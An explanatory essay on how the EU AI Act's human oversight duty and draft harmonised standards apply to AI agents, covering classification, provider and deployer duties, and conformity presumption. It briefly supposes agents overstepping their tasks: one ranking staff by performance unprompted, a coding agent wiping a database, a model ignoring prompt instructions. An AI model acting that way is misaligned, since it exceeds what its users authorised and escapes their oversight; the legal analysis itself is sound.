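# How European Harmonised Standards Turn the AI Act's Human Oversight Duty into Requirements for AI Agents

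## The human oversight duty and what an AI agent is

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties increase with the risk an AI system poses, and the heaviest apply to high-risk systems, which serve certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use.

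AI agents make effective human oversight hard. An AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools such as e-mail or a database, and carries out a series of actions with few or no human approvals. Agents are valuable to an organisation because people don't have to approve each step. Most of that saving is lost if a person checks every step, but it is difficult to call the oversight effective if nobody checks anything. Lawyers saw this difficulty before agents became common. Working from the text as it stood in spring 2024, Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, found it unclear how anyone could meet such demanding oversight rules in an application whose whole point is to save money by deciding on its own.

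Article 14 does not resolve this, because it is an essential requirement, which in product law means that it fixes a result and leaves the technical means open. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC now have to define effective oversight in terms that an engineer can build to and an assessor can test. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests in support of an EU law. A provider who follows them gains a legal presumption of compliance. The draft on human oversight, now numbered prEN 18229-3, went to public enquiry in summer 2026. Until early 2026, human oversight was part of a broader draft, prEN 18229-1, which also dealt with logging and transparency and now covers only logging. Publications from before the split therefore discuss oversight under the older number. According to the European Parliament's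 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published by then, on quality management, so Article 14 remains the only settled text on oversight.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended many parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the consolidated text.

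The idea behind the human oversight duty is older than the Act. Griesel and Matschak trace it to the ethics guidelines of an expert group set up by the Commission, and then to the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which gave concrete examples of oversight. A person might validate an output before it takes effect, or review it afterwards with the power to revise it. A person might watch the system at work and step in or switch it off. Designers might also build in limits at which the system hands the decision over to a person. The legislature wrote the duty's five paragraphs around the result that oversight must achieve, and did not make these examples a compulsory list.

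**Paragraph 1** sets out the core duty. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during the period of use. The paragraph does not define "effectively" by a response time, a ratio of people to decisions, or an error rate. It does require that oversight be possible while the system is running, so a thorough review before launch or an audit a year later cannot satisfy it alone. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which maps EU rules onto agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight that a provider has merely designed from oversight that people actually exercise. They read the Act as requiring the second. That is a strict reading of a paragraph about design, but the word "effectively" supports it.

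Paragraph 2 of Article 14 says human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers both the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The legal definition of such misuse, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* prints beside the text, includes misuse that may result from foreseeable interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". That phrase hardly matters for a conventional scoring tool, but an agent constantly interacts with other software, so its provider has much more to foresee.

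The same paragraph singles out risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, so oversight is partly a backstop. The expert group had similarly suggested that intensive testing might make up for weaker human supervision. But a provider cannot use a vigilant overseer to make up for an inaccurate model, because the other requirements apply in any case.

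**Paragraph 3** deals with how much oversight and where it comes from. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context of use. They can be of two types, and a provider may use either or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before marketing, where that is technically feasible;
- measures that the provider identifies before marketing and that the deployer then puts in place.

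In both cases the provider identifies the measure, so a provider that leaves oversight to its customers still has to work out beforehand what they should do.

The reference to autonomy matters most for agents. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe the level of autonomy as "an important consideration" for a provider devising oversight measures, and add that systems that work with little or no human intervention in high-risk areas may raise additional risks. Greater autonomy therefore increases the provider's oversight duty, and a provider cannot argue that its agent needs less supervision because it was built to run unsupervised.

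**Paragraph 4** is the most detailed and the one that a test can most easily take hold of. It concerns the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight. The headings of the draft standard call such a person the "designated person"; "overseer" is shorter. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
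- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- (d) decide in a given situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it has produced;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which is a condition in which it causes no further harm.

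The provider's duty is to make these abilities possible, not to ensure that a particular overseer uses them. Point (b) is the oddest of the five because it asks only for awareness of a bias, not its absence. It is also aimed "in particular" at systems that inform decisions people then take, so the drafters were not thinking mainly of agents that take the decision themselves.

Points (c) and (d) refer to the system's "output". For a tool that scores loan applications, the output is clearly the score. An agent works in runs, each a complete execution of a task from instruction to end state, and a run may produce dozens of intermediate results that nobody sees. The Act does not specify whether each of these is an output that the overseer must be able to interpret and reverse, or whether only the end result counts. Points (a) and (e) fit agents better because they concern the system's operation.

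Nannini and colleagues think paragraph 4 does not generally require a person to approve an agent's actions beforehand. In their view, the words "appropriate and proportionate" make the form of oversight depend on the findings of the provider's risk management. An action that leaves only acceptable risk can go ahead without prior approval, while one that is irreversible or seriously affects fundamental rights may need a person to step in before it happens. This reading is persuasive, largely because of the paragraph that follows.

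**Paragraph 5** applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act expressly requires human confirmation before action only for this kind of system. This leaves room for other agents to act before a human confirms, provided that the overseer actually has the five abilities.

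### The deployer's part

Article 14 covers the design of the system, so it applies to the provider. The person who oversees the system works for the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

The people a deployer assigns to oversight must have authority, training and support. An employee who can see a problem but needs a manager's consent to halt the system lacks authority. One who is allowed to press the stop button but doesn't know what normal operation looks like lacks training. "Support" is the vaguest requirement. It presumably includes time and staff, but the article gives no figure for either. Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's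 oversight measures.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to it.

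The Digital Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged but softened Article 4, on AI literacy. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but expressly does not require them to guarantee a specific level for any individual. This change does not relax the rule for overseers, who must still be competent to be assigned the role. The European Union also put Article 26 on the list of provisions for which the Commission is to issue guidelines, which also includes Articles 8 to 15, so official guidance on both parts of the oversight duty should follow.

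Because the two articles split the duty, the provider designs the controls without knowing who will use them, and the deployer chooses that person. Oversight can fail even when both do their part properly. For example, a well-designed alarm may reach someone who has several other tasks to handle. A test done before the system is marketed can examine the controls, but it has to make assumptions about the person who will use them.

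The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a regulated product (Annex I). The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties because the standards and the national authorities were late.

### What an AI agent is

The Act does not define "AI agent". On the help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, European Commission staff note that people use the term loosely and for different kinds of artefact. They see broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in information from its environment, processes it and carries out actions that may affect that environment.

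That minimum would include a thermostat with a language model in it. Nannini and colleagues describe agents more fully, by five functions that are more useful for thinking about oversight. An agent plans by breaking a goal into sub-tasks and ordering them. It uses outside tools, such as databases, web browsers or other programs, and this is mainly what separates it from a language model that only returns text. It carries out intermediate steps without a person's approval for each. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending messages, editing records or making payments. Finally, it adjusts to feedback, so when a step fails it may retry, choose another route or refer the matter to a person.

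The third part is a matter of degree, ranging from agents that ask for confirmation before every action to agents that never ask. The difficulties with Article 14 grow as agents ask less often. They are greatest where unapproved actions also change the outside world, because the overseer may then learn of an action only after it has affected someone else.

Agents are not a separate legal category, so Article 14 can apply to them only if they are AI systems as defined in Article 3(1). The Commission's guidelines divide that definition into seven elements, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets all seven.

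| Element of the definition | How an AI agent meets it |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | It is software running on computers. |
| Varying levels of autonomy | It takes steps between instruction and end state without approval for each one. |
| Possible adaptiveness after deployment | Some agents build up a memory or learn in use. The element is optional, so an agent that does neither still qualifies. |
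| Explicit or implicit objectives | The task it receives is an explicit objective; others may follow from its training. |
| Inference from input to output | A trained model works out what to do next from what it has received. |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | It produces rankings, messages and choices between actions. |
| Influence on physical or virtual environments | Its tools alter files, accounts, calendars or machines. |

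The autonomy element of the definition is easy to meet. Under the guidelines, a system that needs a person to type in every input still has some independence of action if it generates its output by itself. A simple CV-scoring program and an agent that runs a whole hiring process both meet this test, and the definition brings both under the Act without distinguishing between them. The distinction comes from Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

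The sixth element has caused an argument. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the current definition might not capture the autonomous actions of agents. The concern is presumably that the definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, which a system gives to somebody, whereas an agent also acts itself, for example by sending an e-mail or cancelling an order.

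However, there are three reasons to think that agents fall within the definition. First, the list opens with "such as", so it is not exhaustive. Second, the European Commission explains in its guidelines that a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, becomes a decision once it is applied automatically. It describes a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention, which is close to a description of an agent's action. Third, the Digital Omnibus added to the Act a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code, AIH 0401, covers AI systems based on emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The legislature did not define the term there, but listing agentic AI among types of AI system would make little sense if agents fell outside the definition.

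The Commission also says on its help page that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". It describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary", and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, a provider who assumed that the definitions do not cover agents would be taking a considerable risk.

Most agents also contain a general-purpose AI model, the kind of large model behind a chatbot. The Act has separate rules for the companies that develop these models, while Article 14 applies to the system that contains the model. If a software firm builds an agent on another company's model and sells it for a high-risk use, that firm is the provider that must make oversight possible, even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

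### A recruitment agent

An imaginary employer receives 500 job applications a day and uses an AI agent to handle them. The agent reads each application, ranks the applicants against the job requirements, e-mails rejections and books interviews with the highest-ranked applicants. It has access to the applicant database, an e-mail account and the interviewers' calendars. Products of this kind exist. Nannini and colleagues include a recruitment agent in their catalogue of common types, though theirs drafts the rejection e-mails without sending them.

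A software company developed the agent and sells it under its own name, which makes that company the provider. The employer is the deployer and has assigned oversight to a member of its human resources staff. A run begins with the day's applications and ends when the agent has sent the last rejection and scheduled the last interview, and nobody approves the steps in between.

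## When an AI agent falls under the duty

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. If an agent is not high-risk, its provider has no duty under Article 14 to let anyone monitor, override or stop it, no matter how much it does unsupervised.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the "only relevant determinant" under Annex III is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. The agent's degree of autonomy therefore does not affect its classification. A CV-ranking agent is still high-risk if the provider requires a recruiter to approve each ranking, and running unsupervised does not make a photo-sorting agent high-risk. Autonomy matters after classification,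 when Article 14(3) ties the amount of oversight to it.

These guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the adoption date. There is less official guidance on agents specifically. The European Commission's help page confirms that the high-risk rules apply to an agent that "classifies as a high-risk AI system", but this does not help determine whether an agent is high-risk. The draft guidelines add only brief but important remarks on agentic systems.

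### The test in order

The provider has to classify the agent before marketing it, starting with Annex I, which lists EU product laws such as those on medical devices and machinery. An agent is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a component now counts only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. An agent that only assists users or makes a machine run more efficiently is not a safety component merely because it is inside the machine.

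Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so an agent working in one of these areas is covered only if its use is listed. An agent that answers new employees' questions about company policy works in personnel management, but the European Commission places it outside the recruitment use because those employees have already been hired.

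An agent with a listed use under Annex III can still escape through Article 6(3), which exempts a system that its provider intends to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
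- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly because the rules they set aside protect fundamental rights. Under all four, the system must not materially influence the decision. A program that files visa documents in fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. A system that gives a caseworker a specific recommendation does not qualify either, because recommending is already part of the assessment.

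None of the four exceptions applies to an agent that profiles people. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Predicting who will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can check the classification and penalise a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

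Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot split an agent into modules and claim an exception for each, even though most of the agent's steps look clerical on their own. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. It extends this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A module keeps its exception only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape the examination of individual cases.

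### Nine uses of agents

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common uses and identify the laws that apply to each. Most of these agents share the same design, a language model that calls tools, but their legal position differs widely. The table shows only the results under the AI Act. "Transparency" refers to Article 50, which includes the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

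| Use | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, looks up orders, issues refunds | Transparency; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
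| Sales and marketing | Drafts messages, runs advertising campaigns | Transparency |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency; more if it feeds high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | High-risk if it concerns critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Manages e-mail, books travel | Transparency |

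Two rows need correction. The healthcare entry is too broad because an agent that only schedules appointments is unlikely to meet the definition of a medical device. The marketing entry is too lenient, at least on the Commission's reading, because an agent that places targeted job advertisements can fall under the recruitment use.

### Recruitment, coding and customer service

The recruitment agent is high-risk because ranking applicants involves both filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, which Annex III lists. The ranking is almost certainly profiling too, so no exception applies. The Commission would exempt a separate tool that only schedules interviews or only acknowledges applications by e-mail. But this agent's rejection e-mails and calendar entries put its ranking into effect, so its provider would be unwise to design oversight for the ranking step alone.

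A coding agent normally falls outside the high-risk class, because no Annex III use covers software development itself. Article 14 therefore does not apply to it, even though an agent that wipes a customer database may do far more damage than a poor CV filter, which is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues instead connect coding agents with the transparency rules and, if their code goes into digital products, with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of such products. This changes if the provider adds a purpose listed in Annex III. An agent that also scores programmers for their appraisals, or allocates tasks according to their past behaviour, would come under the employment heading.

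A customer service agent can become high-risk gradually. A telephone company's agent that answers questions about bills, for example, is not high-risk. On the European Commission's reading, it stays outside the high-risk class if it explains the terms on a credit application, or even if it tells applicants how particular answers may affect their chances, because it is helping the applicant and taking no part in the assessment. It can also handle complaints about a refusal, as long as it does not reassess the applicant.

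The company then lets the agent use payment histories to decide which customers may have a new contract. The agent now evaluates creditworthiness, which the Commission defines as people's ability and willingness to pay, and the Act's recitals name telecommunications as an essential service. One listed purpose is enough to bring the agent under the duty, even though nearly all its conversations are still about bills. For credit scoring, however, the Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose, so the provider would need Article 14 measures only for the credit decisions. The duty would not have applied if all the customers were companies, or if the agent only checked applications for forged documents.

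Responsibility depends on who extended the agent's job. If the software firm that sells the agent added credit decisions as a feature, it must meet the high-risk requirements before offering that feature. If the telephone company added them through its own instructions and database connections, it has probably become the provider under Article 25.

### A general-purpose agent put to a forbidden use

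Article 25 is harder to apply to a general-purpose computer-use agent, which operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. For example, an employer might use the agent to screen job candidates even though its terms of service exclude recruitment.

The first question is whether the exclusion is genuine. Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. The European Commission adds that a ban in the terms is insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing. If the agent's website has a video of it sorting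 CVs, the ban has little effect. The agent was then high-risk from the start, so its provider already owed the Article 14 duty and the employer is an ordinary deployer.

If the exclusion is clear and consistent, the agent was not high-risk when the provider sold it. Article 25(1) then decides who is responsible. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

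- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The employer has done the last of these, so it becomes the provider. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems and names deployers among those it can apply to, and it would apply to few of them if putting a system to a new use never counted as modifying its purpose. This answers the objection that the original provider defines the intended purpose, so a customer who ignores the terms misuses the agent without modifying its purpose. A department that sets up accounts, instructions and a feed of applications for screening has very probably modified the purpose. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes in ten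 CVs has done so. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help with such cases.

The employer can only partly build oversight into a system it did not design. It can restrict what the agent is able to do, for example by giving it read-only access to applications and no e-mail account, so that the agent can only hand a ranking to a recruiter. Nannini and colleagues recommend such external limits even to providers who control the whole design, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. But the employer cannot easily find out how reliably the agent judges CVs, or give the recruiter the means to interpret a ranking, and Article 14(4) calls for both. The employer has also taken on all the other duties of a high-risk provider, including risk management and technical documentation.

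Article 25(2) normally obliges the original provider to give the new provider information and technical access, but not where the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that shifts the duty to the employer therefore also releases the company best able to help it. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help needed, but a company that has forbidden the use is unlikely to want such an agreement. In practice, the employer would have to stop using the agent for recruitment or buy one made for that purpose. This outcome is reasonable, provided that the personnel department realises it has become a provider.

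### The maker of the model

The company that made the underlying model has different duties. It must document the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models, the company must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and secure it. None of these duties requires the company to ensure that a person can oversee a recruitment agent.

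The agent's provider must obtain the model maker's documentation and, as Nannini and colleagues explain, account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. A company that makes both the model and the agent has both sets of duties. An agent developer who fine-tunes someone else's model seldom becomes a model provider, because the Commission's non-binding threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated a systemic risk, although the same properties do not make an agent high-risk.

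The Commission's remark on linked actions concerns systems rather than models, and only systems whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that presents a safety benchmark for agents, goes too far in reading the remark as potentially putting all general-purpose models in the high-risk category.

### Does a test based on use suit agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents expose a deeper fault in the Act, which tacitly relies on three assumptions: that a system's boundary can be drawn at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among distinct actors. These assumptions may hold for conventional systems but become "brittle" for agents that act and adapt by themselves. The paper adds that agents widen the existing information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers.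 The employer with the computer-use agent faces this problem.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". An agent works in a loop, choosing its tools and next steps as it goes, so it finds routes to its objective that nobody programmed. The paper also argues that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds when an agent is made up of several parts.

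Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's approach. They argue that the legislature deliberately regulated AI systems rather than technical designs so that it would not have to revise its definitions whenever the technology changed. They accept that agents strain the framework, but criticise existing legal scholarship for not engaging with the standards and product-safety rules through which providers actually comply. They recommend that a provider start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

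When an agent has a stated job, the defenders have the stronger argument. The point about unprogrammed routes does little to weaken it, because the intended purpose concerns what the agent is for, not the method it uses. A recruitment agent that invents a new way of ranking applicants is still a recruitment agent. Its changed behaviour may affect whether it still complies, but not why it was high-risk.

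General-purpose agents differ because the user sets a new task in each run, long after the provider has written the documentation. Nannini and colleagues see a dilemma for the provider, which must either restrict the agent's purpose, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules it can foresee applying. A month after their paper, the Commission's draft made restricting the purpose harder by requiring consistency across all of a provider's material.

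Even a provider who manages that consistency cannot rule out a high-risk step during a harmless task. Suppose a manager asks a general-purpose agent to put together a project team, and the agent, unprompted, ranks the staff by their past performance. Annex III covers the evaluation of workers, but the provider excluded that use and the manager never asked for it. Article 25 makes someone a provider for changing a system's purpose, but it is hard to say that anyone changed it here. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III as new risks emerge, but that would not settle this case because the evaluation of workers is already listed.

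## How a standard becomes a presumption of conformity

The provider of a high-risk agent must meet Article 14 and be able to prove it. The provider can choose how to prove compliance, but the Act makes one route easier. If a system complies with a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity doesn't apply to uncited standards, so a provider who follows the draft prEN 18229-3 today gets technical advice but no legal protection.

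EU product law has left technical detail to private standards organisations since 1985, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The method developed around physical product safety. The AI Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which is why making these standards has led to a legal dispute.

### What the Commission asked for

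A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission tells the standards organisations which legal requirements to cover. The Commission issued its first request on AI, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the legislature adopted the Act. In June 2025 it replaced M/593 with M/613, which reflects the final text of the Act and sets a new deadline. The experts could continue their earlier work under the new request. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue page for the quality management standard, links that standard to both requests.

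M/613 covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. The human oversight section of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is two sentences long. It requires CEN and CENELEC to write specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14".

"All elements" covers the overseer's five abilities, the measures that a provider builds in or leaves to the deployer, and the rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification. A standard that dealt only with stop buttons would not satisfy the request. But the Commission doesn't indicate how quickly an overseer should be able to react, or how many agents one person may supervise. It leaves these questions, which the legislature also left open, to the standards bodies. The general part of the request refers to special rules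 on sector-specific oversight in this section, but the section contains none. The reference is probably left over from an earlier version.

The general requirements, which apply to all ten subjects, are more informative. Where applicable, a standard must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance. It need not address every intended purpose, but it must at least offer a range of technical solutions for providers to choose from. JTC 21 could therefore describe several forms of oversight and let the provider of a recruitment agent choose differently from the provider of an agent in a power station.

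The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as what people in the field accept as good practice, not necessarily including research that is still experimental. This definition keeps untested ideas out of a document with legal effects, but it is hard to apply to agents because developers have had little time to agree on good practice for supervising long runs. The Commission does not mention agents in its request, but it does tell the standards bodies to consider systems that continue to learn after they are put on the market, which would include an agent that builds up a memory in use.

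### From draft to citation

JTC 21 writes the standards in working groups. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who work by consensus. Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for human oversight. In February 2026, seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. These officials explain the law, comment on drafts and warn of problems, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

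When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, where the national standards bodies publish it and collect comments from anyone interested. Under the usual rules, these bodies, which are the members of CEN and CENELEC, then hold a formal vote, and ratification completes the adoption. The document is then a European standard, but it still carries no presumption of conformity.

The Commission then assesses the standard against the Act and the request. For the AI standards it relies on its own staff, with support from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. They use a checklist that the Commission has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Several of its criteria matter a great deal for human oversight:

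- the text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way;
- the standard must avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably;
- requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources.

The last criterion limits what prEN 18229-3 can achieve. The standard can require a recruitment agent to show its overseer which rejections it is about to send, but it can hardly require the employer to give the overseer enough time to read them, because that concerns the employer's resources. The criterion fits the law, since Article 14 is also a duty about design. However, whether oversight works depends heavily on matters the criterion excludes.

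Some oversight requirements are also hard to test reproducibly. An assessor can repeatedly check whether a stop command halts all of an agent's tools within a set time. It is harder to test whether a recruiter notices that the agent has begun to reject qualified applicants, because the result will vary with the recruiter, the workload and the time of day. Drafters may therefore prefer controls that are easy to test, even where the person's performance matters more. Usability trials with enough participants can give repeatable results, but they cost more than testing a stop command.

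Under the rule against interpretation, JTC 21 cannot decide what "effective" oversight means in law, because that is up to the Court of Justice. But repeating the word in a standard would not help engineers, so JTC 21 has to find technical conditions that make oversight effective without presenting them as a definition.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts an implementing decision and publishes the standard's reference, but not its text, in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally if it thinks the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

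### What the presumption covers

Article 40 grants the presumption only to the extent that a standard covers the legal requirements. A provider has to check this coverage in an annex at the back of the standard, which the Commission's request calls Annex Z and which usually appears as Annex ZA. The annex matches clauses of the standard with provisions of the Act and must identify any relevant requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. If a term in the standard differs from the Act's definition, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails.

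Suppose the finished oversight standard had an Annex ZA that listed the ability to stop the system as fully covered and the ability to interpret its output as partly covered, but left out automation bias. A provider whose recruitment agent followed every listed clause would have the presumption of conformity for the stop function. It would still have to supply its own evidence for the uncovered part of interpretation and for all of automation bias, so it could not truthfully advertise the agent as "presumed compliant with Article 14".

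References between standards can narrow the coverage further. Under the request, a clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. Logging and human oversight are now in separate drafts, but an overseer often needs logs to find out what an agent did during a run. If the oversight standard leaves the details of those logs to prEN 18229-1, a provider may have to apply both standards to get the full presumption of conformity.

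The presumption can be rebutted. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI standards explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which must disprove conformity. An authority might show that the agent does not follow the standard, or that it follows the standard but still breaches the Act. For example, a stop button might pass the prescribed test while hundreds of rejection e-mails, already handed to a mail server, continue to go out. If that means the system has not come to a halt in a safe state, passing the test does not protect the provider.

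The presumption also applies only to the system's compliance with the requirements that the standard covers, so it does not show that the employer has chosen a competent overseer under Article 26.

Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider with a better way of supervising agents may use it instead, but must then show with its own evidence that the method satisfies Article 14. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry, that following harmonised standards can be the only practical way for companies to demonstrate compliance. A large developer may be able to pay to justify its own method, but a small company selling one recruitment agent will probably follow the standard.

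### Common specifications

Article 41 allows the Commission to set the technical requirements itself, as common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if it has not already cited a harmonised standard for those requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

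Common specifications give the same presumption as a cited standard, but they are harder to set aside because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline for the human oversight standard, so the Commission can rely on that ground for adopting common specifications. It would find it harder to argue that no citation is expected, because the draft has gone to public enquiry. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not then planning common specifications, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. Guidance might arrive sooner, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

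### The timetable

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that there were significant delays. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission then adopted M/613, which set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. No AI Act standard was ready by that date.

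The standards organisations tried to speed up the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported two decisions by the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board to support JTC 21. One, of 30 September 2025, dealt with proposals for new projects, which take up experts' time even when there is market demand for them. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC also agreed that an AI standard could be published directly after a favourable enquiry, without a formal vote, and that small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves months, but it makes the enquiry the last formal opportunity for national bodies to reject a text.

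The split of prEN 18229-1 into separate drafts should also help, because a disagreement about logs need not delay the oversight standard. The Digital Omnibus also gave JTC 21 more time by postponing the high-risk duties.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission issues the first request, M/593 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces it with M/613 |
| 31 August 2025 | Deadline for all the requested standards |
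| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 7 August to 7 October 2026 | Public enquiry on prEN 18229-3 in Germany |
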